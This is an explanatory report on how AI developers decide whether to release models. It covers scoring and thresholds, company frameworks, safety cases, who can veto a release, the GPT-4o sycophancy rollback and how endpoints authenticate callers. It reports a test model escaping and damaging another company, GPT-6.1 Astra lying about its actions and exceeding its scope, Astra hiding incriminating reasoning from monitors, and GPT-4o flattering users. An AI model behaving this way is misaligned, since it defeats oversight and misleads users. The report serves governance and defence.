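| Resists misuse for cyberattacks | 30% | 95 | 84 |
| Stays within its authorised tasks | 20% | 40 | 81 |
| Completes ordinary work | 20% | 98 | 83 |
| Weighted total | | 84.9 | 82.6 |

Model A has the higher total, although it scores only 40 for staying within its authorised tasks. Under a rule requiring at least 75 on every test, A would fail and B would pass. The total fails as a measure here because a high score on one test can offset a low score on another, but refusing questions about weapons does not reduce the damage a model does when it deletes a customer's files without permission.

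Minimums have drawbacks too. A model that scores 76 on everything passes while one with a single 74 fails, even though several mediocre safeguards may together be worse than that one low score. The pass marks can also be arbitrary. A sensible procedure is to reject any model that misses a minimum, assess the combined risk of each remaining model, and use a weighted total only to choose among the acceptable ones. OpenAI's framework is closer to separate minimums than to a total, since the company reviews the tiers for each category of risk.

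### Three arguments for release

A developer can defend a release by arguing that the model cannot cause a particular harm, that safeguards prevent it, or that the release adds little to what people can already do. Each argument needs different evidence.

A model's inability to cause serious harm is the simplest ground for release because it still holds if someone steals the model or removes its safeguards. This ground depends entirely on how well the developer has measured the model's abilities. The Hugging Face break-in shows the danger of underestimating them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

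If a model does have the dangerous ability, the developer has to rely on safeguards. It must show that they work against determined attackers and that nobody can simply bypass them. Several layers help, though less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter on its own would also catch 90%, only 1% get through both, provided that the two fail independently. But wording that gets past the model may also get past the filter, and attackers look for such wording. Safeguards also cost money and use computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the computing power those runs need.

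The third argument is that a release adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what already exists. Publishing a fact that is in every textbook, for example, adds almost none. But the argument becomes unreliable if every developer compares its model with the newest rival, because small increases compound. If five releases in a row each raise the risk by 10%, together they raise it by about 61% (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61).

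A fixed baseline prevents this drift. OpenAI measures a novice's gain in making biological or chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares one of its thresholds with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Another OpenAI rule works in the opposite direction: the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without similar safeguards, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI adds two conditions, without which the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone: the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's own safeguards must stay on the more protective side.

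### The rules at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It sets four main capability thresholds, and for each, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that its systems will not cause a specified catastrophe.

Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it can do the work of one of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing them.

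Another threshold covers systems that could sabotage the organisations that rely on them. The last, on automated research, is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider it met if automation probably doubled the pace of AI progress, meaning two years' progress in one. For example, if models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, the doubled rate would be 81-fold.

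Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It reasons that if one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It also publishes Risk Reports that explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. OpenAI instead requires residual risk to fall within an acceptable level. A company that weighs benefits can defend a larger risk if the model is useful enough, so its decision depends heavily on who estimates the benefits. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, found the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

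Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), when a model reaches one, the company prepares a response plan for its internal councils to review and approve. If the company sets the alert at the dangerous level, the plan may come too late for that model. Setting it comfortably lower gives the company time to build safeguards.

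### Three decisions from 2026

#### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than Sol, and also found and exploited two unreported flaws during the test. In separate expert-led work, it broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and an operating system.

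OpenAI released the model two days later, so it had to justify the release by its safeguards. These were meant to prevent both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. At first, OpenAI allowed only a small group of testers to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and it planned to give defenders wider access later. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. Filters and monitoring provide further protection when the model doesn't refuse.

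Much of the published evidence compares Astra with its predecessor, Sol, and supports the claim that Astra behaves better. But Astra is more dangerous when it misbehaves, so a lower failure rate doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk. OpenAI also checks the model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour, but it found Astra less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information, which casts doubt on the monitoring. OpenAI disclosed this weakness on the day of release and said it was still investigating. It regards the model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer.

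#### GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version of its model. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. The model persisted with difficult tasks better than earlier ones did, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and respect for limits.

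According to *Wall Street Journal* reporting quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was sometimes dishonest about which actions it had taken. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base.

OpenAI's stated reason for withholding the model was how it tended to behave, not a new capability threshold. A gain in persistence did not make up for worse results on scope and honesty. A rule with a separate minimum for each measure works this way, though OpenAI has not published the minimums.

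#### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic reportedly treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons. For models that reach the threshold for known weapons, its policy calls for filters on harmful requests, exemptions for trusted users, a continuing search for ways around the filters, and stronger security. If a model also reaches the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic extends protections at least this strong to a wider range of uses.

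That extension could block more legitimate biology, so a mistake in either direction does harm. The threshold for novel weapons is also unusually hard to test. Evaluators would have to compare the model with world-leading specialists, of whom there are only a few hundred, on work that nobody can safely carry out in full.

### Safety cases

A safety case explains why test results justify a release, which a list of the results alone does not do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

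The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Suppose the main claim is that public access to a hosted model will not make a major cyberattack significantly more likely. Part of an invented safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can reach the model only through the endpoint | A security audit and an attempted break-in by hired experts | A stolen copy of the weights |
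| The safeguards stop nearly all requests for help with attacks | Two months of attempts by skilled testers | A method that gets past them repeatedly |
| Staff find and block a successful attacker within an hour | Timed exercises that staff did not expect | An attacker who spreads the work over many accounts |

The table shows that the claims about safeguards and staff both depend on the claim about the endpoint, because neither safeguards nor staff protect against a stolen copy. Separate test scores would hide this dependence. If the security audit is weak, excellent results in the other rows don't make up for it.

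The people who write a safety case know which conclusion they are supposed to reach, so they may collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The usual remedy is a reviewer with the time and authority to challenge the argument. A column listing what would defeat each claim gives that reviewer a place to start.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed assessing safety during training, before release. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. The Hugging Face break-in, in which a model under test did real damage to another company before any release, explains the timing. OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents.

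OpenAI's proposal is less demanding than its title suggests. It would require the documentation, but it treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because AI models become more complex in unexpected ways as their abilities grow.

By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases in its own work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outside users. The evidence changes between these stages. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how the model behaves. Outside users need a model that can reach real files and websites, so the argument for safety has to rely more on the model's good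 behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

### Are the thresholds too elastic?

OpenAI says that it judges all the evidence holistically when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Critics can reasonably reply that a company under commercial pressure may reach whatever conclusion it needs. The definitions use terms vague enough to allow this, such as "substantial", "meaningful" and "reasonably hardened".

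A purely numerical rule would have problems too. A rule based only on the ExploitBench score, for example, would have classed as dangerous a model that had merely memorised the answers. Such rules can also miss a model that is dangerous in a way the test doesn't cover.

OpenAI has sometimes decided against its commercial interests. It gave Astra its highest cyber rating, delayed parts of the work and later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are evidence that the process can stop or slow a release. They are weaker evidence about borderline cases, where a company could decide that a model falls just short of a threshold without outsiders noticing. Companies can limit that freedom by deciding in advance what score triggers a deeper review, assuming the worst when results are unclear, and publishing the reasons for their decisions.

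The complaint that criteria are not comparable is harder to answer. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which promotes a capability registry of its own, objects that "Critical" is a threshold OpenAI sets on its own scale and assesses itself. The definitions support this objection. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes an incident with more than 50 deaths, whereas Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. For known biological weapons, OpenAI asks whether a novice could create the threat. Anthropic asks whether people with basic training could also deploy it, and whether the damage could be catastrophic. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Anthropic warns that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should decide which arguments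 are adequate.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed common thresholds for the industry. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show they have sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

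Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays several reservations from the news site TechCrunch. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity measures general ability, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in what they can do with a computer network or a virus. A shared scale would at least need the same test material for every developer and independent testers.

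### How an ordinary organisation decides

A hospital or bank that buys an AI product can't test whether the underlying model would help someone build a weapon, so it relies on the developer's published evidence for such risks. But it can judge the risks of its own use much better than the developer can, and it can usually compare the product with the way its staff already do the work.

A hospital considering a program that drafts discharge letters should compare letters doctors write themselves with program drafts that doctors have corrected. If doctors catch most of the program's errors, testing the uncorrected drafts would exaggerate how many errors reach the final letters. But a trial with unusually attentive volunteers would make the program look better than it is if tired doctors approve whatever appears on the screen. The hospital should therefore test the whole process under normal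 working conditions, and the people assessing the letters shouldn't know how each one was produced.

The sample has to be large enough to show a difference. Suppose doctors alone leave out an important change of medicine in 4% of letters, and the new process reduces this to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, the hospital needs about 1,100 letters from each process. With 100 from each, it would expect four omissions against two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

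An average improvement can also hide a new danger. The program might make fewer mistakes overall but sometimes put one patient's diagnosis in another's letter, replacing frequent small errors with rare serious ones. The hospital should set a separate minimum standard for each serious kind of error and for important groups of patients, such as those who take many medicines. It also needs a way to notice repeated faults quickly, because software can make the same mistake on every ward on the same day, while doctors' mistakes tend to vary.

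The existing process is sometimes a poor standard for comparison. If a bank's staff already reject too many good loan applicants from one district, a program that does the same is unacceptable even though it is no worse. Other processes are so slow that the delay causes harm, as when family doctors hear nothing for two weeks after their patients leave hospital. A program that makes slightly more minor errors but sends discharge letters the same day may be safer, provided it meets the minimum requirements for serious errors.

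## Who takes the decision, and who can stop a release?

Several people with different powers usually take part in a release decision. The organisation may go ahead with a release that an adviser recommends against, but someone with a veto can block it alone. Job titles don't reliably show who has which power, so it helps to follow a decision through each company.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the release approval process for models that might cause severe harm. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report and either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper tests. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists each way the harm could happen and the measures meant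 to prevent it. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The SAG cannot block a release even by withholding its advice, because the framework allows leadership to decide without it. Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Within a year, leadership could therefore replace a member who kept opposing its launch plans.

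The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports. The board can also reverse a decision, which is the only formal power in the framework to overrule the chief executive. But the framework doesn't require the board to approve a release in advance, and a reversal is much less effective after launch, especially if people have already downloaded the weights. For the EU, OpenAI gives oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary but doesn't specify a power to stop a release.

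OpenAI makes the decision itself, though outside experts can give the SAG their opinions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that the company signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026.

OpenAI has changed who prepares the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this, and says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, separate senior staff now cover separate subjects. A danger that spans two subjects, such as a model using its hacking skills to escape supervision, could be missed unless Jain or the SAG considers the subjects together.

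The roles may change again. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework and holding back some research until the work met a tougher security standard. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed with their workloads until then. Under a fixed requirement like this, less senior staff don't have to win an argument with the chief executive to refuse to start a job.

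### Anthropic

Directors normally answer to stockholders, who may want an early launch. Anthropic has an unusual body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* describes its original design, in which five members with no financial interest in the company can select and remove a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of carrying out Anthropic's safety policy. In October 2024, chief science officer Jared Kaplan took over the post from his fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer (*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*). Such an officer understands the models well and has the standing to challenge colleagues, but also helps run the company that gains from releasing the models.

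thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the February 2026 version of the policy as setting up veto points for big advances in capability, with the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust. The same commentary argues that these points bind the company only loosely, because Anthropic can change the policy at any time. Anthropic did issue five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, though some changes strengthened oversight. Since April, Anthropic has had to brief the Trust regularly, and the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewer. This gives the Trust better evidence, which is different from a power to stop a launch.

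If Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on low marginal risk, GovAI reports a stricter rule under which both the board and the Trust must approve it. Otherwise, the Trust's strongest power is over seats on the board, and replacing directors is a slow way to stop a model that can reach the public within hours.

The company can also stop releases when its policy does not require it to. On 30 November 2026 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Twenty days earlier, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company had begun presenting its planned share sale to investors. The pause is therefore some evidence that Anthropic's management will accept a commercial cost, but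 outsiders cannot tell from it who could have imposed a pause if management had opposed one.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind gives the decision to internal councils. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework lists three examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company makes it generally available only after the appropriate body has found the safety case adequate. That body can therefore block a release by withholding approval, which OpenAI's SAG cannot do. But all three councils are part of Google, and the framework does not specify which one decides in a particular case.

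### The official who accepts the risk

In US federal agencies, one authorising official takes responsibility for each computer system's risk. This official receives NIST's authorisation package and cannot delegate the decision or the signature. OpenAI's chief executive, by contrast, can designate someone else to accept a model's residual risk.

The authorising official usually controls the system's budget or runs the work that depends on it. The head of a benefits office, for example, would have to answer for late payments if a new system stayed switched off, and for exposed personal records if it went live and failed. Because the official has a stake in the decision, independent judgment has to come from someone else. If a system's failure could do serious damage, NIST's rules call for assessors who are independent of the people who build and run it.

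| Organisation | Who can block or reverse a release | Who advises or reviews |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or designee; the board | Safety Advisory Group, outside experts |
| Anthropic | Chief executive, chief science officer, board and Trust for big advances, on thezvi's reading; board and Trust when the case rests partly on marginal risk | External reviewers of Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind | The council responsible for the safety case | Staff who prepare the safety case |
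| US federal agency | Authorising official | Independent assessors |

### Builder, reviewer and approver

An ordinary company can get much of the same protection through separation of duties, in which different people build, review and approve a system. At a bank that wants a chatbot for its customers, engineers build it, a colleague from outside the project tests it and the head of customer service approves it. Builders tend to test the situations they had in mind when they wrote the software. An outside reviewer is more likely to check what happens when a customer mentions a bereavement or types in Polish.

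The bank's review is not independent if the project leader sets the reviewer's pay or edits the test report before the approver reads it, even if the form names three different people. The reviewer should report to a manager outside the project and send the test results straight to the approver.

A company with five employees can't staff three separate roles for everything. It can have a second engineer review the work and the owner sign the approval. It can also pay an outsider to review anything that could seriously hurt a customer. Stopping a system should be easier than starting one. Two people might have to agree before a chatbot goes live, but any engineer on duty should be able to switch it off.

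### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers had doubts. It withdrew the update within days. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also changed the use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

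Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff and a comparison with a small number of users. The safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured invented facts and deception, mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

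The automated results for OpenAI's update generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, citing the users' positive response, and later called this "the wrong call".

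The user trial was particularly weak evidence about sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. If testers measure a model by asking people which answers they prefer, flattery can raise its score. A larger trial of the same kind would have measured that preference more precisely without revealing the problem.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some of them for deeply personal advice, and OpenAI acknowledged that the behaviour could raise concerns about mental health. Staff watched the early reactions for two days and by Sunday could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On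 Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer account, published on 2 May, disclosed the testers' doubts. Neither names the person or committee that approved the launch. The SAG's procedure probably did not apply, because it covers releases with a plausible chance of crossing a threshold for severe harm, and a change of personality would rarely do so. OpenAI had also removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework ten days before the rollout finished.

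OpenAI then changed its launch criteria. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems would be reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. These criteria were meant to allow refusals like the September 2026 decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns about its honesty and respect for limits.

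### When the approver gains from the launch

A company receives the income from a launch, but other people may suffer much of the harm. Suppose a release would earn a company $50 million and carries a 2% chance of an accident that costs $5 billion. The expected harm is $100 million. If the company would have to pay only a fifth of the damage, its expected loss is $20 million, so it would expect to gain $30 million from the release even though the expected result for everyone combined is a loss of $50 million.

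This can affect the decision even when the approver is honest. A delay is certain to cost money this quarter, while the accident it is meant to prevent may never happen. Under that pressure, people can easily ask for more proof of a warning than of good news. In the GPT-4o case, the good news was that users liked the product, which is also the result a company selling subscriptions would want. OpenAI's accounts contain no sign that revenue decided the matter, but they describe a process in which measured popularity outweighed a warning from experts.

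### Ways to protect a warning

The strongest remedy is a veto for someone who does not gain from the launch. That person's independence depends on who can appoint, pay and dismiss them, and on whether a release needs their approval or goes ahead unless they object. Requiring approval lets them take the time to read the evidence. Without that requirement, a release can go ahead because they were too busy to review it.

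Recording dissent is a weaker check, but it takes little effort. The approver can still overrule an objection, but knows that a board member or a court may later read the objection. OpenAI says it documents the decisions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and lets employees request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. If leadership went against the recommendation, an employee who sees this can raise a specific concern.

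That employee also needs protection from retaliation. OpenAI has a policy for raising concerns and says it investigates reports of possible violations. Anthropic updated its equivalent policy in February 2026 to add reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. These policies are poorly suited to a case like GPT-4o, however, because a tester who feels that a model is slightly off has no violation to report. The people who run the ordinary review therefore have to take the warning seriously.

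Escalation to the board works best with a fixed trigger. If staff have to decide each time whether a disagreement is important enough to escalate, most will decide it isn't. A company could instead require the board committee to hear from both sides before a release whenever the chief executive overrules the safety reviewers. Anthropic's rule on marginal risk is similar in that the type of argument determines who must approve it. The Trust can also address the public through its closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

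### Does a veto make refusal too easy?

People who run products have a good argument against an independent veto. A reviewer may lose their job for approving a harmful system, but rarely hears from the people a rejected system would have helped. If a hospital's reviewer blocks a program that sends discharge letters on time, late letters keep harming patients and nobody connects the harm with the refusal. A cautious reviewer could also keep asking for more tests indefinitely.

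This is a strong argument against giving reviewers an unlimited veto. It is weaker when the veto covers only severe harm to outsiders, or releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights. There, a mistaken refusal usually delays the release by some months, while a mistaken approval may be impossible to undo. For most other systems, the federal arrangement seems better, in which one person answers for both the benefits and the harm, and independent assessors supply the evidence.

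Organisations can also make it harder for a reviewer to refuse a release by requiring written reasons, a deadline and a statement of what evidence would change the answer, and by letting the product team appeal to the board. OpenAI asks the SAG to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which is reasonable as long as the SAG can still recommend a complete stop.

The GPT-4o testers might not have used a veto if they had had one, since they could not yet say what was wrong. A power to postpone the release would have suited them better. With a few more days, OpenAI could have asked them for examples of the odd behaviour and used those to write a test.

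## How does a model endpoint check who is calling and what they may do?

The invented approval record for the discharge assistant limits its use to 60 doctors on four wards. For a hosted model, much of the enforcement happens at the endpoint, which checks each caller before the model receives any text.

### From the application to the model

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's discharge assistant for a draft letter. The hospital's server connects to the supplier's endpoint using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that web browsers also use. The endpoint presents a certificate that links its name to a public key. It then proves that it holds the matching private key by making a signature that only that key can produce and that anyone can check with the public key. Encryption prevents anyone on the network in between from reading the patient notes that the server sends. At this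 point the server has confirmed that it is connected to the supplier, but the endpoint has not yet identified the caller.

The calling server sends a credential, such as a secret key, with its request. The endpoint looks up the credential's account and checks whether it may use the requested model and tools. It then checks the account's quota, which limits requests, text or spending over a period. Filters examine the request before the model answers, and may examine the answer too.

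Finally, the endpoint writes a log entry with the account, the time, the model version, any tools and the outcome. It should also log refusals, because a run of failed requests can be an early sign of an attack. It should leave out the credential, since anyone who can read the log could copy it.

Web servers report failures with three-digit status codes. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the rules for connecting AI applications to tools and data, uses 401 for a missing or invalid credential and 403 for insufficient permission. By general web convention, 429 means the caller has exceeded a limit. When a cybersecurity request is refused on safety grounds, OpenAI says the caller may receive an error such as `cyber_policy` or a response in which the model declines to help.

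| Check | Typical reason for refusal | What the caller receives | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The credential is missing, invalid or out of date | 401 | Obtain a valid credential |
| Authorisation | The account may not use this model or tool | 403 | Ask an administrator for permission |
| Quota | The account has sent too many requests | 429 | Wait, or ask for a higher limit |
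| Safety filter | The content appears to break a rule | An error that names the policy | Correct the request, or appeal |
| The model's own training | The model declines the task | An ordinary answer containing a refusal | Clarify the purpose, or appeal |

A developer who mistakes a 403 error for a safety refusal may spend days rewriting prompts when the account lacks permission. The order of the checks also saves money, because the endpoint can reject an unidentified caller before using the expensive processors that run the model.

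### What a thief gains from a copied credential

An ordinary API key works for anyone who copies it until someone revokes it, so a thief could use it for years to run up charges and read any files the account can reach. An organisation can reduce the damage by accepting the key only from its own network addresses.

Keys leak because people copy them into code, build settings and messages. Researchers can search public code for strings with a provider's known prefix, such as `sk-ant-` for Anthropic, but the count is a poor estimate of how many keys a thief could use. It includes revoked keys and made-up examples from manuals, and it misses keys in private code and on laptops. To learn which keys still work, researchers would have to send requests with other people's credentials.

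A short-lived token is worth less to a thief. OAuth is a widely used standard in which an authorisation server issues tokens that other services accept. A token for the hospital's server might contain these fields:

```
issuer:     hospital login service
subject:    discharge-assistant-production
audience:   supplier's model endpoint
issued at:  09:00
expires:    10:00
scope:      request drafts
```

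The issuer signs the fields together, and the endpoint checks the signature with the issuer's public key, so changing the expiry time makes the token invalid. The audience is the service that should accept the token, and the scope is the set of actions it permits. A thief who copies this token at 09:50 can request drafts from one service for ten minutes. That may still be long enough to do harm, because 20 requests a second for ten minutes is 12,000 requests. A short life therefore works best with a quota.

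Some programs also receive a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that they exchange for new access tokens. Someone who steals a refresh token can keep obtaining access after the first access token expires. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for programs that can't store a secret securely, such as an app on a user's phone.

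#### Removing the stored secret

The hospital's server still has to prove that it is entitled to a token. If it stores a password to do this, a thief can steal the password instead. Workload identity avoids the problem because the cloud platform can already identify the programs it runs. The platform signs a short-lived token that identifies the program, and the program exchanges it for a token from the model provider. OpenAI's *GitHub Actions* describes how an automated build job can call the company's API this way without a stored key.

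OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* requires the platform's token to include an issuer, audience, subject, expiry and time of issue. OpenAI checks these and the signature, then returns a token that lasts at most an hour and expires no later than the original. The program gets no refresh token, so it has to repeat the exchange to get another token. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* lets administrators set the new token's lifetime from one minute to 24 hours, with a default of one hour. Anthropic also limits that lifetime to twice the time remaining on the original, with a minimum of one minute. If the platform's token has ten minutes left, OpenAI's token lasts at most ten minutes and Anthropic's at most 20.

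This arrangement leaves no stored key to copy, but an attacker who takes control of the hospital's server can keep requesting new tokens from the platform. Anthropic warns that the arrangement is only as secure as the identity provider that signs the original token.

If an old API key remains in a program's settings after the migration, Anthropic's software uses that key instead of workload identity, without warning. The hospital could then believe it had removed its stored secrets while every request still used one. Administrators should remove the key from every setting, confirm which credential the program is using, and then revoke the key.

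#### Proving possession of a private key

In ordinary TLS, only the endpoint has to present a certificate. In mutual TLS, the caller also presents one and proves that it holds the private key by signing data from that connection, so a copied certificate is useless without the key. A thief who copies the key from an ordinary file can impersonate the caller until the certificate expires or the provider stops accepting it. If the key is instead stored in a chip that never releases it, the thief has to control the machine itself.

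OpenAI's version has two weaknesses. When OpenAI exchanges a certificate for a token, it doesn't check the lists of revoked certificates that issuers publish, so after a theft an administrator has to block the certificate in OpenAI's own settings. The token also isn't tied to the certificate that obtained it. A program must present both a token and an accepted certificate to use the API, but OpenAI checks them separately, so a thief with a stolen token and a different accepted certificate might pass both checks. Including a fingerprint of the original certificate in the token would prevent this.

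| What the thief copies | What it gives access to | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Everything the key may do | Until someone revokes it |
| Access token | The actions in its scope, at one service | Until it expires, often within an hour |
| Refresh token | New access tokens | Until it expires, or the server replaces or revokes it |
| Token obtained through workload identity | The permissions of one program | At most an hour at OpenAI, 24 hours at Anthropic |
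| Certificate without its private key | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Certificate and private key | Everything the certificate's owner may do | Until the certificate expires or the provider rejects it |

### Roles, attributes and approved versions

Under role-based authorisation, an administrator gives each account a role, such as "ward doctor", and each role a set of permissions. Roles are easy to understand and check, but a hospital that wants different rules for every ward, product and type of patient soon needs hundreds of them. Attribute-based authorisation applies a rule to facts about the caller and the request, such as the doctor's ward and the length of the patient's stay. One rule can cover many cases, but it's harder to see who has access.

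OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* gives an example of an attribute rule for a build job on GitHub, a website where programmers store code. The job must come from the company's code repository and run from its main branch. Without the second condition, an engineer's experimental copy of the code could obtain the same access as the finished product. OpenAI rejects the exchange if more than one rule matches, so overlapping rules can't combine to give extra permissions.

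Least privilege means giving each program only the access its work requires, but default settings don't always do this. If an OpenAI administrator lists no permissions in a rule, the token can do everything the underlying account can. Anthropic's default scope gives a token the same access as an API key for the same workspace, which is a division of a customer's account. Accepting these defaults shortens the credential's life but doesn't reduce its access.

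Separate projects for testing and production also limit the damage from a mistake. Engineers change test software often, and more people usually have access to it. If the test project has its own credential and contains no real patient records, a thief who copies that credential can't read any. A faulty test that sends requests in an endless loop uses up the test project's quota rather than the wards'.

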